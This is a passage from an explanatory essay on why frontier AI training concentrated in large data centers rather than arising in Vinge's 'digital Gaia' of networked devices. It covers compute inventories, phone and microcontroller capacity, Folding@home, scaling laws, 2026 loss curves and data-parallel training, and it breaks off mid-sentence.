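# Why AI capability concentrated in large data centers instead of spreading across networked devices

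## The digital Gaia scenario and the terms needed to judge it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, after which events become very hard to foresee. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science-fiction novels, gave the idea its current name and described several routes to it. In the route he called digital Gaia, the small processors inside ordinary objects become so numerous and well connected that their network is a being more intelligent than any person.

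Developers produced the most capable AI systems of the 2020s in hyperscale data centers, which are very large computing sites that one operator runs as a single pool of machines and that can draw hundreds of megawatts or more. Embedded processors (chips built into a product to do that product's job, such as the controller in a washing machine) did spread into almost everything. Edge devices (computers at or near the place of use, such as phones, laptops, cars and sensors) did too, but advanced AI did not arise in either.

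### What Vinge claimed, and how firmly

Vinge first raised the idea as an aside. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. Vinge expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030. The list leaves out a network of embedded processors, which he mentions later, when he imagines how the arrival of superhuman intelligence might look. If networking reached into embedded systems everywhere, he wrote, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened." This conditional remark describes how the event might appear, and it would also fit an AI built in one place that then spread through the network. Vinge later told Marshall, in *time will tell*,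 that he had left digital Gaia off the 1993 list and had only mentioned it in passing.

By 2005 Vinge was treating digital Gaia as a separate scenario. At the USENIX conference that April, Vinge (2005) asked what would happen if "fine-grained distributed systems", meaning communicating processors embedded throughout the physical world, were aggressively successful. He warned against relying on any single grand projection and recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for symptoms of each. At another conference in September, Vinge (2005) included the same "what if" in his list and called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he thought it the most likely outcome barring catastrophe. He also devoted a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, to the alternative.

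In *2020 Computing*, Vinge (2006) used the name "digital Gaia" in a more modest sense, without claiming that the network would think. He predicted that within fifteen years trillions of tiny devices would identify and locate themselves and communicate with their neighbours. They would form a layer beneath the existing Internet and do much of the sensing that science needs.

The version people usually cite dates from 2008, when Vinge wrote for a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduced his five routes, and the fifth reads: "The network of embedded microprocessors becomes sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being." The other four mark its edges:

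- In the AI scenario people set out to create superhuman intelligence in computers, whereas digital Gaia is a property of a network whose parts have other jobs.
- The Internet scenario counts humanity as part of the superhuman being, together with its networks, computers and databases; digital Gaia consists of the devices alone.
- Intelligence amplification (through computer interfaces) and biomedicine both enhance human minds, and digital Gaia leaves those as they are.

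Vinge expected some combination of the five scenarios. In the abridged article in Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), he adds that digital Gaia would be nothing like a human, and that it would be harder to deny than the Internet scenario because the everyday world would become so strange. He never specified how effective a network must be to count as "sufficiently effective", which makes the scenario hard to test.

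His most confident statement came two years later, in notes for a July 2010 talk to AI researchers. The notes describe an extreme spread of networked sensors, effectors (parts that act on the world) and logic, both free-standing and built into people and their artifacts. Vinge (2010) called this a "clearcut, credible path to the Singularity". In a talk about political movements at the C5 conference that year, Vinge (2010) also described the stages in which the hardware would develop. Embedded systems come first, then networked embedded systems, then hardware spread so finely that most physical objects can identify and locate themselves and can in principle reach any other object. The two obstacles he named were supplying power to nodes that work hard and clearing away dead ones.

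In interviews, Vinge used the scenario partly as a provocation. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, a 2012 *Wired* interview, he called it "a sort of internet under the internet" and the most alien of the possibilities, and said he liked to bring it up as an example of something plainly strange. He told Moravec much the same in *The Singularity and schools*. Moravec introduced the answer as a hint that a digital Gaia of "networks plus people" was the most likely route, but in that answer Vinge discussed embedded processors separately from the combination of the Internet and humanity.

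Vinge was less settled about the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In the April 2005 talk, he used the distributed scenario to illustrate a soft takeoff, which would last years and leave time to plan and to build goodwill with the new entities. In 2008 he described a hard takeoff that began when a research group's experiment finally worked and was over in hours. He named only the Internet route to Marshall as a plausible soft takeoff and said the others could be soft or hard.

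Vinge considered digital Gaia credible but never claimed it was the most likely route. In his talk notes, he also doesn't explain how networked controllers would acquire abilities that none of them had separately. The closest he comes is a list of biological styles of problem solving in the April 2005 talk, which includes neural nets and "programming as an exercise in training/teaching". AI systems did acquire their abilities through training, and the way training works determines which machines can take part.

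### Training and running a very small model

Suppose a manufacturer wants a washing machine to estimate how long a load will take, and uses this formula:

minutes = *a* × (kilograms of cotton) + *b* × (kilograms of wool) + *c*

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are the model's parameters, also called weights. They are learned in training and determine what the model does. The manufacturer has two data points. Two kilograms of cotton took 40 minutes, and two kilograms of wool took 20.

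Training means adjusting the parameters on data until the model performs well. If all three start at zero, both predictions are zero and the errors are 40 and 20 minutes. A standard method, gradient descent, multiplies the error at each data point by the input that goes with a parameter, adds up the results, and changes the parameter by a small fraction of the total. With a fraction of one tenth, *a* rises by 0.1 × 40 × 2 = 8, *b* by 0.1 × 20 × 2 = 4, and *c*, which applies to every load, by 0.1 × (40 + 20) = 6. The procedure then repeats with the new, smaller errors.

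| Round | *a* | *b* | *c* | Prediction for the cotton (true: 40) | Prediction for the wool (true: 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 22 | 14 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 31.6 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 14.7 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Eventually | 15 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

Two data points cannot determine three parameters. The values 20, 10 and 0 fit just as well but would give different answers for other loads, so a real manufacturer would want more data.

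Inference means running the trained model to get an output. For two kilograms of cotton and one of wool, the trained parameters give 30 + 5 + 10 = 45 minutes, and inference doesn't change them. The washing machine needs only the formula and three numbers, and the factory could have done all the training beforehand. In *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, Poleg compares a model to a capital asset because a company develops it once and operates it for as long as it is useful.

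A language model works the same way, but with text instead of laundry. It processes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. In the main stage of training, the error measures how badly the model predicted the next token in a piece of text. During inference, the model produces an answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the parameters.

A frontier system differs from the washing machine in how much arithmetic it requires. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A single estimate of washing time takes four FLOP (two multiplications and two additions). A round of training takes about 23, so six rounds take about 140. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International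 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A small processor doing a billion FLOP/s would finish the washing-machine training in well under a millionth of a second, but it would need about three billion years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

A billion such processors would need a little over three years if they divided the work perfectly. That is long but imaginable, so the weakness of each chip does not rule out the scenario, and the difficulty lies instead in dividing the work among them.

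If one washing machine holds the cotton record and another, across town, holds the wool record, each can work out its own share of the changes to *a*, *b* and *c*. Under this method, though, both need the combined result before starting the next round, so three numbers must cross the network each time. Latency is how long a message takes to arrive, and bandwidth is how much data the link carries per second. If a message takes 50 milliseconds, six rounds involve about 0.3 seconds of waiting for less than a microsecond of arithmetic, so the processors are idle almost the whole time. More bandwidth would not help, since the message is only a dozen bytes long.

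Bandwidth also limits the training of large models across networked devices. A hundred billion parameters at two bytes each come to 200 gigabytes. Sending them once over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes nearly four and a half hours, and training needs a great many rounds. Engineers can compress the messages or exchange them less often, though both make training somewhat less effective. Inference needs no network when the whole model fits on one device. When it does not fit, the device can send a short request to a larger computer and receive a short answer.

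### Where a model is trained, where it runs, and who owns the machines

"Centralized" and "distributed" are too coarse for these cases because a model's training, its operation and the ownership of the machines can each be central or dispersed independently of the other two. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, may be trained in a single data center and then run on a million privately owned laptops. In federated learning, people's phones keep their data, do part of the training and send back only model updates, but one company still directs the process. A company can also train one model across several distant data centers, which disperses the machines while their ownership stays concentrated.

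| Arrangement | Where training happens | Where the model runs | Who owns the machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial chat assistant | Usually one or a few data centers | Data centers | The developer or its cloud suppliers |
| Open-weight model on a laptop | Data center | The laptop | The developer's side for training, the user for running |
| Federated learning on phones | Phones, with a central server combining the updates | Phones | Phone users; a company owns the server |
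| Multi-site training | Several data centers | Usually data centers | One operator or its suppliers |
| Decentralized training over the public internet | Machines in many places | Any machine large enough | Many parties |

In the strong version of digital Gaia, capability is dispersed in all three respects. The objects themselves would have to develop and exercise it, and they belong to whoever bought them. A weaker version is much easier to picture. A developer trains a model in a data center and copies it into appliances, or connects the appliances to it. The appliances might well seem to have wakened, as in the 1993 remark, to someone living among them. But their capability would have come from the data center, and whoever controlled the training would have decided what they could do.

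Vinge was aware of the rivalry between the two kinds of hardware. In his July 2010 notes, he recommended Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus* for its long conflict between cloud-based "big iron", meaning large central computers, and processors spread through everything.

Vinge was right that embedded microprocessors would spread. In a talk transcribed in *vernor vinge on out cyberworld* (2006), he called them already "pretty ubiquitous" and gave an economic reason, which was that engineers could make products such as typewriters and washing machines cheaper to build by replacing moving parts with software. But a chip chosen to replace a moving part needs only enough computing power for that job. Some years later, Vinge told Moravec that the networking of these processors was also advancing very fast. A great many of them were eventually networked, but advanced AI capability did not arise there.

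## Where the world's computing capacity sits, and what Folding@home did with the dispersed part

Existing counts do not support the explanation that networked everyday devices had too little combined computing power for advanced AI to arise in them. In 2007, most of the world's computing capacity was in machines that people kept at home and at work, and on paper the combined capacity of the phones in use today still comes within a small factor of that of the AI chips in data centers. A volunteer project called Folding@home put part of this dispersed capacity to work, and its record is a good guide to the kinds of work such capacity can do.

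### The world's computing capacity from 1986 to 2007

In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, Hilbert and López (2012) estimated the world's computing capacity for the years 1986 to 2007. They multiplied the number of devices of each kind by the speed of each device and added the results, using about 300 sources on computation alone. They measured speed in instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic step of a processor, such as adding two numbers.

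The inventory divides computers into two groups. General-purpose computers do whatever the user wants, and include personal computers, servers, supercomputers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers are built into other products and do one job. Of these, the inventory covers only microcontrollers (the chips in microwaves and washing machines), digital signal processors (found in CD players and modems) and graphics processing units, or GPUs (which draw images on a screen).

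General-purpose computers could perform 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, according to the pair's first report of their results, published in *Science* in 2011. Adding application-specific chips raises the total about thirtyfold, to 196 × 10^18. The general-purpose share of the total fell from 41% in 1986, when the total was 730 × 10^12 instructions per second, to 3% in 2007.

Very little of this capacity was in the small controllers that Vinge had in mind for digital Gaia, even though 97% of it was in chips built into something else. Microcontrollers supplied most of the world's capacity until the mid-1990s, when GPUs overtook them. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion*, separated the growth that came from more chips from the growth that came from faster ones. Between 1986 and 2007, the number of application-specific chips rose by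 about 14% a year, and the average capacity of each rose by about 63% a year. Over 21 years, that compounds to roughly sixteen times as many chips, each nearly 30,000 times as fast on average. Hilbert attributes the acceleration mainly to graphics chips. People who play video games will pay for a faster GPU every few years, but there is no reason to make a washing machine's controller thousands of times faster.

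The inventory counts every computer as if it ran all the time, so it measures what the hardware could do, not how much people used it. Its total is too low because the list of application-specific chips is incomplete. An instruction on a GPU also doesn't do the same amount of useful work as an instruction on a PC's main processor, and in 2007 GPUs were awkward to use for anything except graphics. Nvidia released CUDA, the software that made general arithmetic on its GPUs practical, only that year.

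### The stock of AI chips and its owners

The GPU then became the ancestor of the main AI chips, and companies began buying these for data centers by the hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates the total from company reports, analysts' figures and press coverage. It expresses the total in H100-equivalents, one of which is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch divides its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. (An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is coarse but often good enough for AI.)

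Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, only about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's rated speed as 1,979 × 10^12 8-bit operations per second, so the 20 million have a combined rated speed of about 4 × 10^22 operations per second.

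Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over the year to mid-2026. Roughly 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025, so the total would be something like 31 million by mid-2026. The capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, as You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

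Ownership of this stock is increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. That would be about a third of what the country has, but still small next to the holdings of the largest American companies.

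There are several reasons not to lean too hard on the 71%:

- The estimates are uncertain. For most of the sales figures, the 90% confidence interval spans about a factor of two.
- The data cover the five largest designers of AI chips and leave out smaller ones. They also ignore the retirement of old chips, which probably makes little difference while the stock is growing so fast.
- The unit reflects specifications on paper, and real performance depends on the workload.
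- Owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, so OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use.

Computing capacity is less concentrated when counted by user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is about 38% of the capacity in operation, assuming that installation takes one quarter. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommender systems for advertising and social media, and other work. The five developers' chips were also spread across more than five data centers. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, where Anthropic trains and runs models, had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of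 2025, or about 3% of the operating total. Even a very large data center therefore holds only a small part of the world's AI capacity, but it has an advantage over the rest because its chips can work together on a single problem.

### What the phones add up to on paper

Phones are the strongest candidate for a dispersed rival to data centers, since billions of people carry one and most recent models include an accelerator for AI arithmetic. No one publishes their total capacity, so any estimate depends on assumptions about how many phones have an accelerator and how fast it is. Apple rated the accelerator in its 2020 phones at 11 × 10^12 operations per second and the one in its 2023 Pro models at 35 × 10^12. Cheaper phones are much slower. A reasonable central guess is 2 billion phones at 15 × 10^12 operations per second each, though the true figures could be much higher or lower.

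| Assumption | Phones with an accelerator | Operations per second, each | Total per second | In H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 billion | 5 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^21 | 2.5 million |
| Central | 2 billion | 15 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^22 | 15 million |
| High | 3 billion | 30 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^22 | 45 million |

On the central guess, the phones have about three quarters of the capacity of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and about half that of the mid-2026 stock. On the high guess, they still have more. The guesses are too uncertain to show which total was larger in 2025, but the two were clearly in the same range. The phones will probably fall behind, because the stock of AI chips more than doubles each year and people replace their phones every few years.

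The same calculation gives a very different result for microcontrollers, the processors at the center of digital Gaia. Manufacturers ship on the order of 30 billion of them a year. If 250 billion are in service and each performs 100 million operations per second, which is generous for the cheapest ones, the total is 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second, equal to fewer than 13,000 H100s. The simple explanation therefore holds today for embedded controllers, which have hardly any combined computing power compared with the AI chip stock, but it fails for phones and personal computers.

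The world's phones and AI chips also have similar total memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their own memory, which often limits how fast a model runs. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second. Two billion phones at 40 gigabytes per second each would have 80 million. The phones' capacity is hard to use because their memory is split into small, separate pieces. A phone may have 8 gigabytes, with perhaps half of it free, so about fifty phones would have to share a 200-gigabyte model and pass intermediate results over wireless links thousands of times slower than their own memory.

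Power and heat reduce the total further. A phone battery stores about 15 to 20 watt-hours, so heavy computation at 5 watts would drain it in three or four hours. A phone also has no fan, so after a few minutes of heavy computation it slows down to avoid overheating and can't sustain its advertised speed. An H100 can draw 700 watts around the clock because the data center supplies the electricity and removes the heat.

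Phones are also available for only part of the day. If each one could work for the six hours a night when it is charging, at half its rated speed, together they would supply an eighth of the central estimate, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. If only one owner in a hundred took part, the total would drop to about 19,000, less than 4% of the Rainier campus. Even that may overstate the capacity usable for training, because manufacturers design phone accelerators to run models with low-precision numbers, and training usually needs higher precision for at least some steps.

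AI chips in data centers also fall well short of their rated speed. But their operators decide what the chips run and when, while people buy phones for other purposes.

### How Folding@home divides a simulation

People have been willing to lend their idle computers to causes they liked. Folding@home is the largest example by computing power. Vijay Pande's group at Stanford University started it in October 2000 to study how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and its shape and movements largely determine what it does in the body.

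Researchers can simulate protein folding by computing the forces between all the atoms, moving each atom a tiny distance, and repeating. Each step covers only a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), because longer steps make the calculation unstable. At 4 femtoseconds per step, simulating one microsecond takes 250 million steps, and many proteins need far longer than a microsecond to fold. The steps have to happen in order, since the forces at each step depend on where the atoms have just moved. Dividing one protein's atoms among a thousand homes would not work, because every home would need new positions from the others at every step, and even with a fast internet connection the processors would sit idle nearly all the time.

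Pande's group divided the problem differently. Folding is partly a matter of chance, like radioactive decay. If a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average, a simulation lasting 10 nanoseconds has about a one in a thousand chance of capturing the folding. Of 10,000 such simulations with slightly different starting conditions, about ten should show it. The simulations can all run without exchanging data.

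A Folding@home server sends a volunteer's computer a work unit, which is a file containing the positions and velocities of the atoms and the instructions for a short stretch of simulation. The computer works on it for some hours and returns the result. To extend the simulation, the server makes a new work unit from the end point and sends it to the next computer that requests work. A volunteer who switches off the machine causes little harm, because the server sends the same unit to another computer after a deadline passes.

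The work requires very little network capacity. For example, if a work unit needs six hours of computing and 20 megabytes of transfers, the transfers take 16 seconds on a connection of 10 megabits per second, or less than a tenth of a percent of the time. A machine ten times slower than another finishes fewer units but doesn't delay the other.

Snow, Nguyen, Pande and Gruebele (2002) reported an early test of the method in *Absolute comparison of simulated and experimental protein-folding dynamics*. They ran tens of thousands of simulations of a small designed protein, each lasting 5 to 20 nanoseconds, for a total of 700 microseconds. Their predicted folding times agreed well with laboratory measurements.

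The same year, the biochemist Alan Fersht objected in *On the simulation of protein folding by short time scale molecular dynamics and distributed computing* that the comparison with radioactive decay holds only if folding is a single jump. Real folding has early stages that take time, so very short simulations can catch unusually quick, unrepresentative routes and miss the main one. Fersht accepted that many parallel simulations are valid once each is long enough to get past those stages. Researchers later dealt with much of the problem by using Markov state models. They sort the shapes from all the short simulations into states, estimate how often the protein moves from each state to each other one, and use these probabilities to calculate the slow behavior. The server can then start new simulations from the states with the least data. Later work then depends on earlier results, but the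 server needs to update its plan only occasionally, and delays do little harm.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, took the opposite approach to protein simulation with a computer called Anton. Its 512 special-purpose chips divide up the atoms of a single protein and exchange data at every step over very fast links. In 2010 the laboratory's researchers reported one continuous simulation covering a millisecond of simulated time. Folding@home could collect far more simulated time in total, but it couldn't make a single simulation run faster than one volunteer's computer allowed. Anton's work is tightly coupled, meaning that its parts constantly need each other's latest results, while Folding@home's is independent, meaning that its parts can finish separately. This distinction is the one that matters for AI. Both kinds of work are common in science, and sometimes a clever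 method, like Folding@home's, turns a tightly coupled problem into a mostly independent one.

### The 2020 peak, its results and the decline

Folding@home passed 10^15 FLOP/s in September 2007, with much of that capacity coming from volunteers' PlayStation 3 game consoles. Even allowing for the difference in units, this was a very small part of the 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second that general-purpose computers could perform that year. At the start of 2020, Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices. Then Greg Bowman, who had taken over as director, turned the project toward the proteins of the new coronavirus, and more than a million devices joined within months. For a time in March, volunteers' computers sat idle because the scientists could not prepare work units or add servers quickly enough.

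In April 2020 Folding@home reported a speed of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest listed supercomputers combined. The project calculated this figure by multiplying the number of active devices by a typical speed for each type. For GPUs, it counted the operations an ordinary PC processor would have needed for the same job, about twice as many as the GPUs performed. Zimmerman, Porter, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 simulations go exascale to predict dramatic spike opening and cryptic pockets across the proteome*, counted more cautiously and put the peak at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They listed 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. The GPUs did most of the arithmetic, which fits Hilbert's finding about where dispersed capacity is located.

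Zimmerman and colleagues used Folding@home to simulate a total of 0.1 seconds of the movements of the coronavirus's proteins, far more than the microseconds usual in the field. The simulations showed the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, opening much wider than experiments had captured. They also showed more than 50 "cryptic pockets", hollows that appear only when a protein moves and where a drug might attach. Folding@home also estimated how strongly proposed compounds would bind to one of the virus's enzymes for the COVID Moonshot, an open drug-discovery project. The Moonshot published a new family of candidate inhibitors, though not a finished medicine.

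Within a few years, Folding@home's reported speed fell to tens of petaFLOP/s (1 petaFLOP/s is 10^15 floating-point operations per second), on the order of a hundredth of its peak. Volunteers still had computers, and many must have bought faster ones. But a graphics card drawing 200 watts day and night uses 144 kilowatt-hours a month, and the volunteer pays for it. The pandemic had given people a reason to do so that ordinary protein research did not. Unlike a company that buys 280,000 GPUs, Folding@home could not plan on having the same capacity the next year.

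### The peak as a training run

If Folding@home had kept up its reported peak for 100 days, it would have performed

2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is about what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which the volunteers' machines could have supplied in a day and a half at this rate. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known run when Epoch AI listed it and about 24 times what the volunteers' machines would have supplied in 100 days at their 2020 peak. Still, in April 2020 volunteers were lending one academic project enough raw computing power to train a model well ahead of any that existed.

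The conversion covers only the quantity of computation. The cautious count of 1.01 × 10^18 would cut the result to about 9 × 10^24. No one knows whether the volunteers would have kept contributing at the full rate for 100 days, and the later decline gives some reason for doubt. Many of their GPUs had between 4 and 11 gigabytes of memory, far too little to hold a large model and everything else that training requires. Lower precision, however, would have raised the total, because Folding@home mostly used 32-bit numbers and the newer cards would have been several times faster at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training.

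The most serious omission is communication, because in ordinary training the computers must exchange results in every round. Sending a 200-gigabyte model once over a home connection takes nearly four and a half hours, so 100 days would allow about 540 transfers, even if the volunteers' computers did no arithmetic. Large training runs take many thousands of rounds. Volunteers have since trained language models over the internet by exchanging much less data, but at scales far below this hypothetical run.

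DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence, won a major international test of such predictions in late 2020. DeepMind trained it in about eleven days on 128 TPU cores, or 64 chips, with a combined peak of about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 1/300 of Folding@home's reported peak, and at lower precision. The comparison shows that a group could make an important advance in AI with relatively little total computing capacity, provided the chips could exchange results quickly. It doesn't show that one method was better, because AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape while Folding@home studies how it moves.

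## A frontier training run inside one data center

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 64 chips. Training a frontier language model takes many thousands of chips, which have to exchange results every few seconds for weeks. Developers took on that difficulty because larger runs produced better models, and they could predict by how much.

### Why larger runs paid

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of these values over a large body of text it did not see in training.

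In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, data or computation. The curves were power laws, meaning that each doubling cut the loss by about the same percentage. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind combined parameters and data in one formula:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

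Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. Fitting the formula to more than 400 training runs gave estimates of *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by 21%, and doubling the data shrinks the third by 18%.

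The two papers gave different advice on how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. The 2020 paper favored using most of it for a larger model, and OpenAI's GPT-3 accordingly had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. The DeepMind group concluded that parameters and data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Its test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but took roughly the same computation to train. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 data and got different constants, which also vary with the kind of text. Developers now train well past 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

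Returns diminish quickly under this formula. It gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor *E*. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take a hundred times the computation and lower the loss to 1.81, halving the part that training can remove. Developers paid for the extra computation because small reductions in loss came with large gains in capability, and because they could estimate a large model's loss before buying the chips by training a few small models and extending the curve. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024.

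The computation needed follows a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, another 4. Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

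6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta used 16,384 H100s, each sustaining about 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 40% of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the run takes 67 days, compared with about 3,000 years on a single H100.

### What the 2026 loss records add

For several years the leading companies published little about their own loss curves. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that tracking loss is key to understanding progress in AI, and proposed using it to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. The loss was measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, which are easier to read as the typical probability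 (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token.

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The record covers 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The fit leaves out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a power law, steadily growing computation would give smaller drops each year, so something besides the usual growth must have changed.

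What changed is in dispute. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining (the main stage of training) for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research to computing capacity that was already waiting. If so, the steep part of the curve is a recovery and may not last. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. He relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. For example, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict, which could make a period of real progress look flat.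 Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, though the sample of test code is small.

None of this directly confirms the 2022 formula, because OpenAI plotted loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, which would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Better data is a large part of those methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, so the proportions might differ at the frontier.

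Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, published his company's loss curve in December 2026, and it falls over time too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he considers loss good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but cautions that it leaves out everything the model learns later. Nobody can reliably convert a loss into a list of abilities, either. But companies that expected larger runs to produce better models were right often enough to keep building, and each larger run needed more chips working on the same model at once.

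### One step on 16,384 chips

Llama 3 405B is far too large for one chip. Its weights take 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also requires storing a gradient for every parameter and running averages that the update rule uses. The gradient is a number that gives the direction in which to change the parameter and how strongly. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter in total, or 6.5 terabytes for this model. Meta therefore spread each copy of the model over 128 chips and ran 128 copies in parallel.

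For most of the run, one step went like this:

1. The software takes a batch of about 16 million tokens from the training text and gives each copy of the model 1/128 of it, about 130,000 tokens.
2. Each copy predicts every next token in its share and computes the loss.
3. Each copy works backward from the loss, layer by layer, to compute a gradient for every parameter.
4. The copies average their gradients, so that all of them have the result for the whole batch.
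5. Each copy changes its parameters by the same amounts. The 128 copies are still identical, and the next step can begin.

Two washing machines that each held one laundry record would train the same way, but they would combine three numbers at each step instead of Llama's 405 billion. Each step took Meta about six seconds, and the run needed roughly a million steps.

This arrangement, with many copies working on different data, is data parallelism. Engineers usually average the gradients with an operation named all-reduce. In one version the machines form a ring, and each passes a piece of its gradients to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. A second trip around the ring delivers the totals to everyone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, give the traffic per machine as

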